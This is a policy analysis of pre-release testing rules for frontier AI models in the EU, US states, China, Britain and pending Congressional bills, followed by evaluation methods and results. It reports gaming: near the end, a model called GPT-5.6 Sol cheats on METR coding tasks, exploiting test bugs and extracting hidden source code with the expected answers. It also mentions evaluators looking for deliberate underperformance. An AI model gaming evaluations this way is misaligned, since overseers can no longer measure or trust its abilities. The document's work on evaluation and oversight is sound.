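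Two things could weaken this power. First, the AI Office may not see any test results until launch day, unless it asks earlier or somebody warns it. It should know that a large model is coming, because developers have to notify the Commission about it and confirm their safety framework before launch. Second, a developer might challenge the power in court. The Commission issued the regulation to set out detailed procedures, and the developer could argue that the Act itself only lets the Commission "request" restrictions. It is hard to tell whether that argument would succeed, but a company facing a ban would have a strong reason to try it.

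### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

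A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could apparently comply by reporting that none did, though having to disclose this might embarrass it into hiring one.

SB 53 doesn't give anyone in the state government the power to delay a launch. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer lies about its risks or ignores its own framework. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, and the reputational damage from a public lawsuit over safety might hurt more.

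Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach of California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. They defend it on the grounds that a law written too early can lock in bad policy, while one written too late can leave people unprotected. Legislators are supposed to learn from reports and incident data what stricter rules would need to cover. The paper accepts that further policy should follow SB 53 and says that California has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Its contributors know the subject well but are not all disinterested, since some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports under the law.

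The case for gathering evidence first is strongest when mistakes are small and reversible. It is weaker for a model that can find flaws in every major operating system, because the first evidence of danger might be a successful attack. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send summaries of the risks from models they use only internally to the state. Those summaries could serve as an early warning, but SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a release.

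New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers must publish frameworks, and must report incidents faster than California requires. Under either version, the developer is the first to judge its own model. But the ban would have let the state sue over an unreasonably risky launch even if the developer had filed every required document.

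Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two on outside checks by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. As in California, developers do not need government approval to release a model. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outside verifiers and auditors. Congress could change all of this by overriding state AI laws.

#### Why an annual audit is not a pre-release test

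An annual audit can come months after a model's release. If an auditor visits a developer each January, and the developer releases models in March, July and November, the auditor first examines the March model ten months after launch. By then, a dangerous ability may already have caused harm. Even then, the auditor may only read the records of tests that the company's staff ran in February.

A tester working before release would examine the March model in February, early enough to delay the release or repair the software the model could attack. But the tester would see only what the developer handed over. An auditor with access to staff and records might discover that the developer had skipped a promised safety check in July, let employees use a powerful model for months without the safeguards in its plan, or given testers a weaker version than the one it sold.

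An audit requirement can make pre-release tests more trustworthy without replacing them. Illinois will require audits but will not require companies to bring in outside testers before each launch. The EU's Code calls for outside testers, with exceptions, and leaves most checking of the company's own conduct to the AI Office.

### China's filing and security assessment

China has regulated generative AI services since August 2023 under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if their service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly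 enough to include ordinary chatbots.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes the assessment. The provider has to examine both its training data and the model's answers. People check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider also screens at least 10% of the data with keywords or automatic classifiers, and at least 98% of the screened data must pass.

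To test the model's answers, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 of them. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90%. The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and draws at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The upper limit prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

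The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert state power or harm national unity, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of privacy and other personal rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The assessment focuses more on what a model says than on whether it can break into a computer network or act on its own for hours.

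The pass rates make sense for that purpose. A chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which a censor may tolerate because each one does limited harm. The same rates would make little sense for weapons, because a model that refused 285 of 300 requests for help with a biological weapon would meet the 95% threshold, but the other 15 answers could be disastrous.

The provider can do the assessment itself or hire another firm. It submits the results and the question bank to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them and can test the model with its own questions before the national regulator completes the filing. This is a little like drug regulation, in that the government mainly reviews the company's evidence.

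This is formally a filing, but it works more like a licence because the regulator must accept it before a public service can launch. The system shows that a government can make hundreds of AI services go through review before they reach the public. It provides much less evidence about whether officials could reliably spot dangerous capabilities in such a review, because they have mostly been looking for something else.

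### Britain and Australia

Britain has no law that requires developers to use UK AISI, one of the best-known government testers. The chairs of the EU Code remarked in the Future of Life Institute edition that UK AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce". Developers cooperate anyway. For example, Anthropic reported that UK AISI was among the bodies that attacked the safeguards of Fable 5 before its release in June.

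This is some evidence that a respected tester can get voluntary access, probably because developers find its results useful. But the arrangement has the same weakness as CAISI's, because a developer can decline the test and UK AISI cannot delay a release.

Australia has no law in force that requires AI models to be evaluated before release. Its government set up an Office of AI on July 15, 2026 to design and legislate a national AI standard, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*.

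### How strict is each regime?

The EU is the hardest to classify. The Act alone requires evaluation but doesn't clearly require that an outsider do it. Signatories to the Code must undergo outside evaluation, subject to the exceptions, and the Commission's emergency power gives it a limited ability to block models. China's system looks strictest in legal effect, though a developer worried about its model's hacking ability might find the EU's process far more demanding.

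| Regime | Who is covered | What must happen before release | Must an outsider test? | Who can stop a release? | Closest degree of strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed or designated to carry systemic risk | The developer evaluates the model and reduces risks | Not clearly | The Commission, in urgent cases with an apparent breach | Between notification and evaluation, with emergency blocking power |
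| EU, for signatories to the Code | The same models | Full risk assessment; report due at market entry, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer under its own criteria, and the Commission as above | Duty to undergo evaluation, with emergency blocking power |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A transparency report, at the latest on deployment | No | Nobody under this law | Duty to notify |
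| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Published framework and report, much as in California | No | Nobody under this law | Duty to notify |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, under a framework similar to California's | Disclosure; independent audits are annual, from 2028 | Not before each release | Nobody under this law | Duty to notify, plus audits |
| China | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion | Security assessment and an accepted filing | No, but the regulator reviews the results and can test | The Cyberspace Administration | Close to a licence, mainly for content |
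| Britain | Developers that agree to take part | Nothing | No | Nobody under a frontier AI law | Voluntary access |

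## What would the bills before Congress require?

The American AI Security Act would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a powerful new model and wait up to 60 days for a review before releasing it. Two of the main competing proposals, Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act, would let the developer launch without waiting but give the government ways to stop a model that looked catastrophically dangerous. Congress has passed none of these proposals. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

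### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced this bill on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It is now before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Gottheimer argued for compulsory review in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*. He accepted that "good actors" had worked with the government after Mythos, but argued that the country can't trust every developer to do the same.

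The Commerce Department would write the regulations for "covered foundation models", coordinating with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk. Much of the detail would therefore depend on the administration in office.

Before releasing a covered model, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The plans matter because the same model is riskier if anyone can download it than if 50 hospitals use it under contract. The developer's test results would save the reviewers time, but the reviewers would have to decide how far to trust them.

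Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That puts the bill's scope between those of Trump's executive order and the EU's Code of Practice.

The NSA would have 30 days to complete its review. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* specifies that the agency could extend the review only once, by another 30 days. The developer would then generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government doesn't finish in time, the bill's deemed clearance provision would let the developer deploy anyway.

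### One model on each path

The table is based on a hypothetical model called Heron, which its developer submits on March 1. The assumptions are that the clock starts that day and that the developer can launch as soon as the review ends.

| What the NSA does | What the developer must do | Earliest launch |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes on March 20 with no recommendations | Nothing | March 20 |
| Finishes on March 31 and recommends a better filter for hacking requests | Build the filter, which takes three weeks | April 21 |
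| Extends the review and finishes on April 30 with no recommendations | Nothing | April 30 |
| Extends the review and recommends retraining on April 30 | Retrain the model, which takes three months | July 30 |
| Extends the review and misses the April 30 deadline | Nothing | Just after April 30 |

The 60-day limit covers only the review, so a developer that has to retrain its model could wait five months. A developer that can't carry out a recommendation may have no lawful way to launch, which gives the NSA something close to the power to block a release.

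Heron also launches at about the same time whether the NSA examines it for 60 days and finds nothing or never examines it. Customers couldn't tell from the launch date which had happened, so the government would need to announce which models launched because the NSA missed its deadline.

The developer would have to submit Heron again after any "substantial modification". If regulators applied that label to four upgrades a year, Heron's new versions would spend 120 to 240 days a year in review. If they rarely applied it, a developer could submit a modest model and add dangerous abilities later.

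### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides

Anthropic has privately shared an early draft of its own bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft turns a framework the company published in June into legislative text. The framework would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

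These developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and release a public report on each new model. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

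Suppose Heron launches under this law on March 1, and on March 10 an evaluator concludes that it could help a small group shut down a regional power grid. The evaluator must tell the Commerce Department by March 13, and the department can then go to court. The developer can keep selling Heron until a judge orders it to stop. If the evaluator had found the danger in February, the department could have used the same procedure to prevent the launch.

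Suppose Heron can help criminals steal $300 million from banks but can't help them do anything worse. That falls below Anthropic's threshold, so the government couldn't block the model under this law. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could probably treat the same ability as a serious cyber threat and recommend safeguards.

The threshold would also have constrained the Commerce Department in June, when it forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. The department would have had to persuade a judge that the Fable jailbreak created a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That would have been difficult if, as Anthropic maintained, weaker models could write the same attack code.

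Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on this scale. The test concerns foreseeable risk, so this doesn't show that the threshold is too high. But a judge would have no past disasters for comparison and would have to rely on experts' predictions from laboratory tests.

### How the Great American AI Act led to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. The 269-page draft also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute and $100 million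 a year in authorised funding for three years.

On July 23, the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which updates the draft's commerce provisions, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. They had spent seven weeks collecting feedback and had narrowed the draft's proposed override of state laws. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards) also considered it an improvement, but objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The June draft had included a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation.

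LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty. Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it. A developer that has also earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed private verifier.

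The auditor checks whether the company follows its safety framework, while the verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough. Specifically, the verifier assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a strange job for a private verifier, who would have to weigh faster drug discovery, for example, against a small chance of a pandemic. Two careful verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

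The verifier must report at least every six months, but the bill sets no waiting period before a launch. A company could ordinarily release Heron in March and receive the next regular report in July.

The bill also covers a model that a developer gives only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If those customers must keep the model confidential for security reasons, the developer can delay the public report, but it has to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time the customers get access.

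#### The emergency power

The bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, without going to a judge, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is a stronger power than the court route that the Washington Examiner opinion piece described. The casualty and damage thresholds are the same as in Anthropic's draft, but the list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

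Suppose Heron's verifier identifies such a risk on March 10. The verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, by March 13. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order served on March 15 would take effect at once and could last 45 days, until April 29.

The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to rule, so a request made on March 25 might not be answered until April 24. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after finding again that the danger remained. The developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but generally could not ask a court to stop the provisional order. Heron could therefore be off the market for almost six weeks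 before a judge considered whether the order was justified. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

In exchange, the bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June export order against Anthropic would have been harder to defend under this rule, although the Commerce Department might still have argued that it had a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign militaries.

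Trahan is also planning a revised bill. She published a section-by-section summary on November 19, but not the full text. The main change so far concerns state law.

### The Senate's proposals and other bills

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model it judged unsafe. Stan, relaying a Reuters report that cited Senate aides and people close to the talks, reports that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have.

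The Senate draft would also create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Courts usually apply such a duty after something has gone wrong, but a company that expects to defend its conduct in court has a reason to test thoroughly before release. The government would not need to list every required precaution in advance, but a developer may not learn what counted as reasonable until it loses a case.

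Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, well before Mythos. It would put the Energy Department in charge of testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request, and deploying a model without complying would cost them at least $1 million a day. The bill would not make deployment depend on a good test result.

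Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead testing and give the Commerce Secretary the power to block releases. The MONITOR Act would go further and require approval of each model.

Several other proposals deal with different stages. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Crowell & Moring, companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut down or restrict their models, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown when an AI system caused certain catastrophic incidents. The bill therefore does little to prevent the first incident.

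The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban models that can improve themselves until other safeguards exist.

### Comparing the main proposals

| Proposal and status | Trigger | Evaluator | Deadline | Who can stop a release | State laws |
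|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act; in House committees | Covered models under Commerce Department rules | NSA | 30 days, plus 30; then deemed clearance | The NSA, in effect, through its recommendations | No preemption reported |
| Anthropic's draft; private | Very large models, plus high revenue or spending | Registered outside evaluators | 72 hours to report imminent risk; no waiting period reported | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some |
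| FRONTIER Act; in House committees, revision planned | 10^26 operations, with more duties for richer developers | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Reports every six months or sooner; 72 hours for imminent risk | The Commerce Secretary, with later court review | Overrides three types; the revision would spare stricter laws |
| Senate draft; no text in September | The most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Not public | The government, subject to a court challenge | Overrides state AI laws |
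| AI Risk Evaluation Act; introduced in 2025 | 10^26 operations | Energy Department | No fixed period for a test | Nobody, once the developer has complied | No preemption clause |

### Trigger: computing power, money or ability

A threshold in computing power lets a developer know whether the law applies before it finishes training a model. The FRONTIER Act would count later fine-tuning along with the original training run, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But as training becomes more efficient, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could have abilities that now require more. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so covering such a model would take another act of Congress.

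Financial thresholds spare universities and small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company can release a dangerous model too, especially if it builds on somebody else's. The exact wording also affects which companies are covered. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and earned nothing would meet Anthropic's financial test, which requires high revenue *or* high spending, but would escape the FRONTIER Act's audits because that bill requires both.

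A trigger based on ability, as in the Senate draft, covers the models people are worried about, but nobody knows whether a model qualifies until it has been tested. One solution would be to screen every model above a low computing threshold with a quick test, and fully review only those that score highly.

### Evaluator: the government or private experts

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Reviewers who know which attacks foreign governments are attempting can better judge whether a model would help those governments. Klobuchar also insists that developers work with government experts to test their models.

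The NSA has a conflict of interest, though. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so if a model under review found a valuable software flaw, the agency might prefer to exploit it rather than tell the software's maker.

Private verifiers can pay salaries closer to the industry's and would have no spying mission. But under the FRONTIER Act each developer would hire its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring the verifier to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

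The same bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Without this protection, most organisations might refuse the job, since one claim could bankrupt a nonprofit. But the protection also removes a reason for verifiers to be careful.

### Deadline: deemed clearance or an open-ended wait

Without a deadline, a reviewer can stop a model by doing nothing. Officials may prefer this, because people will blame them for a disaster but probably not for a useful product that arrives six months late. Deemed clearance makes the government bear the consequences of a slow review and lets a developer work out the latest date it could launch, at least if the reviewers have no recommendations. It would also protect developers better than the 30-day limit in Trump's executive order, which they can't enforce in court.

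An understaffed reviewer could let models through unexamined. Suppose the NSA has two teams that each need 30 days per model. If developers submit six models on March 1, the teams can finish four by April 30, and the other two go through automatically. The agency could test the most alarming models first, but it would have to guess which those were. Congress could also cut the reviewers' budget, which would weaken the regime without repealing it.

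Deadlines can distort reviews. A developer might answer questions slowly, hoping that time runs out. An agency with worrying but incomplete results just before the deadline might issue a sweeping recommendation just to keep control of the model. Regulators could discourage slow answers by pausing the deadline while they wait for information from the developer, but an agency could then prolong the review by repeatedly requesting more documents.

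Deemed clearance is much easier to defend if the government can still act after the deadline. A law could combine the NSA's 60-day deadline with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, so that officials who finished late could still restrict a dangerous model. This would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. For those, letting the reviewer ask a judge for extra time would make more sense.

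### Who decides: an official or a judge

Requiring a court order protects developers from political favouritism and decisions based on weak evidence. If one had been required before the June export order, officials would have had to explain their evidence to a judge. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would also have to prove a specific kind of danger, so they couldn't block a model simply because they disliked the company.

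Evidence about a new model's abilities is often uncertain, and some of it may be classified. A judge with no technical background might reasonably decide that the government had not proved its case, even if the chance of a catastrophe was 10%. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly in emergencies, but a developer could publish a model's weights before the government got to court.

There is good reason to let officials act first for a short period, because a wrongful release could be irreversible, while a developer wrongly suspended for two weeks would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first but allows a long wait for independent review. The first hearing is before the Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary has chosen. Letting a court review provisional orders after a week or two would keep most of the speed and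 remove much of the opportunity for abuse.

### Preemption: one national rule or stricter states

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, want to spare companies from following 50 sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the industry group CCIA that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and almost all of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of overriding a few frontier safety laws.

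The case is stronger for pre-release testing. A developer generally launches a model nationwide, so a slow review in one state could delay the release for everyone. Few states could hire enough specialists to run good tests, and federal agencies couldn't easily share classified results with them.

Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, ARI's president, who called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum protection states now provide into a federal maximum. The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use such a clause to challenge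 state measures in court.

The FRONTIER Act would limit state law more narrowly, but its limits cover the core of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, apply general laws such as those on privacy, and regulate businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law.

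Trahan's planned revision would replace this with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who decides which law is more protective. A Utah bill that died this year, for example, would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident, far longer than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but it would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, which the federal bill lacks. A court could compare the two laws clause by clause, and developers would then have to follow a mixture of both. It could also compare them as a whole, in which case a state might lose its stronger clauses because of one weak one.

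## What would evaluators test, and what could the results prove?

Evaluators can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to succeed once, but they can't prove that it is unable to. A model that fails every attempt may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too few tries. A pre-release requirement would therefore give officials stronger evidence for stopping a model that shows a dangerous ability than for clearing one that doesn't.

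### An evaluation in 30 days

Trump's executive order and the American AI Security Act both give reviewers 30 days, though the Act allows an extension. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the last section, submits it for review on Monday, March 1, 2027. No law prescribes a schedule for those 30 days, but a workable one might look like this.

| Dates | Step | What the evaluators do |
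|---|---|---|
| Before March 1 | Choose the risks | Decide which dangers to look for and build the tests |
| March 1–3 | Get access | Check that the model versions work and seal off the test systems |
| March 4–9 | Elicit ability | Try out instructions, tools and budgets |
| March 10–19 | Run the tests | Make the attempts that will count |
| March 20–23 | Test the safeguards | Switch the protections back on and try to get past them |
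| March 24–27 | Write up | Read the logs, draft the report and let the developer check it for secrets |
| March 28–30 | Decide | Compare the results with the threshold |

This leaves 20 days, weekends included, for hands-on work with the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat the ones that went wrong. The tests have to be ready before the model arrives, so evaluators probably couldn't test well for a dangerous ability that nobody expected.

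Thirty days is still generous by past standards. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. Longer reviews also have drawbacks. They delay the release, and evaluators could be testing a version that nobody will use, because developers may keep changing a model until launch.

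### Choosing the risks

The law usually sets the broad categories of danger, but a category like "hacking" is too vague to test. Evaluators have to specify who the attacker is, what the model contributes and what counts as success. They might test whether a model can take over a company's network by itself, which requires a simulated network. Or they might test whether it helps a beginner in a laboratory more than a search engine does, which requires human volunteers and a comparison group.

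They should also decide in advance which results would be alarming. Otherwise a developer, or an official who wants to avoid a dispute with one, can respond to a worrying score by concluding that the threshold was too low.

### Getting access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With "black-box" access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal numbers and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. "White-box" access covers the whole model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a category for material outside the model, such as training details, logs and company documents.

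| What evaluators get | What they can do with it | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | Test what a customer could get the model to do | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| The model with safeguards off | Measure what it could do for someone who had stolen it or got round its protections | Whether the protections work |
| Its reasoning traces | Tell a refusal from a real failure, and spot cheating | Anything the model doesn't write down |
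| Its weights and internal activity | Look for hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance | How the company uses the model |
| The company's internal records | Check the developer's own tests, past incidents and use by staff | Anything the company never recorded |

METR (2026) illustrates the access a well-connected outside evaluator gets in practice. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning traces, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The list doesn't include the weights. Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for these methods comes from open models, where researchers have used them to uncover harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed.

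Developers limit evaluators' access mainly because they fear leaks. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal details of its design. But those probabilities also let evaluators get precise estimates from fewer runs, so deeper access can partly make up for a short review. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site. They argue this would reduce the risk enough, but nobody has tested it at the scale a mandatory regime would need.

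### Bringing out the model's ability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators rewrite the instructions, give it better tools, let it work longer and have it try again. If they stop too soon, the score understates what the model can do.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of hacking tests in which AISI normally limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. The limit suited AISI's purpose of comparing new models with old ones, but a regulator who took the limited score as the most the model could do would have underestimated it.

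A reasonable standard would require evaluators to put in at least as much effort as the attackers the rule is meant to stop. Evaluators can feasibly match a small criminal gang, but matching a foreign intelligence service is much harder, and no evaluator can match what millions of users will try in the months after release. Evaluators can narrow the gap by training the model further on dangerous material, which makes it refuse less often and brings out abilities that prompting alone might miss.

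### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI built a test called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the test, which it did in three of its ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

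The average number of steps completed is worth reporting alongside the number of complete takeovers, because a model that usually gets stuck at step 22 could still be very useful to a criminal who can do the last ten steps himself.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed six of ten attempts. Two models with the same true success rate of 45% would still differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The newer version also completed three of ten attempts at a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had never completed. This also suggests improvement, but ten attempts are too few to measure it precisely.

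AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say how the model would do against a well-protected target. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would have to decide whether a model could foreseeably cause a billion dollars in damage. Three takeovers of an undefended practice network would be relevant evidence, but an expert witness would still have to argue that the model could cause damage on that scale.

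### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and nobody showed the participants how to use the equipment.

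Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI lowered it) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

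These results are only mildly reassuring. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The trial could not have fit into a release review. The laboratory sessions alone took 58 days, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and the American AI Security Act would allow 60 days for a review with an extension. The results came out in February 2026. Two newer models came out during the trial, and the researchers added them partway through.

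A reviewer with 30 days would have to combine an old trial with quick written tests of the new model. The written tests may overstate the danger, since Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on such tests did not carry over to laboratory work. But newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them, so the old trial may understate the danger. Running such trials continuously, separately from product reviews, would at least keep the baseline recent.

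### One model, three time horizons

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

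| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

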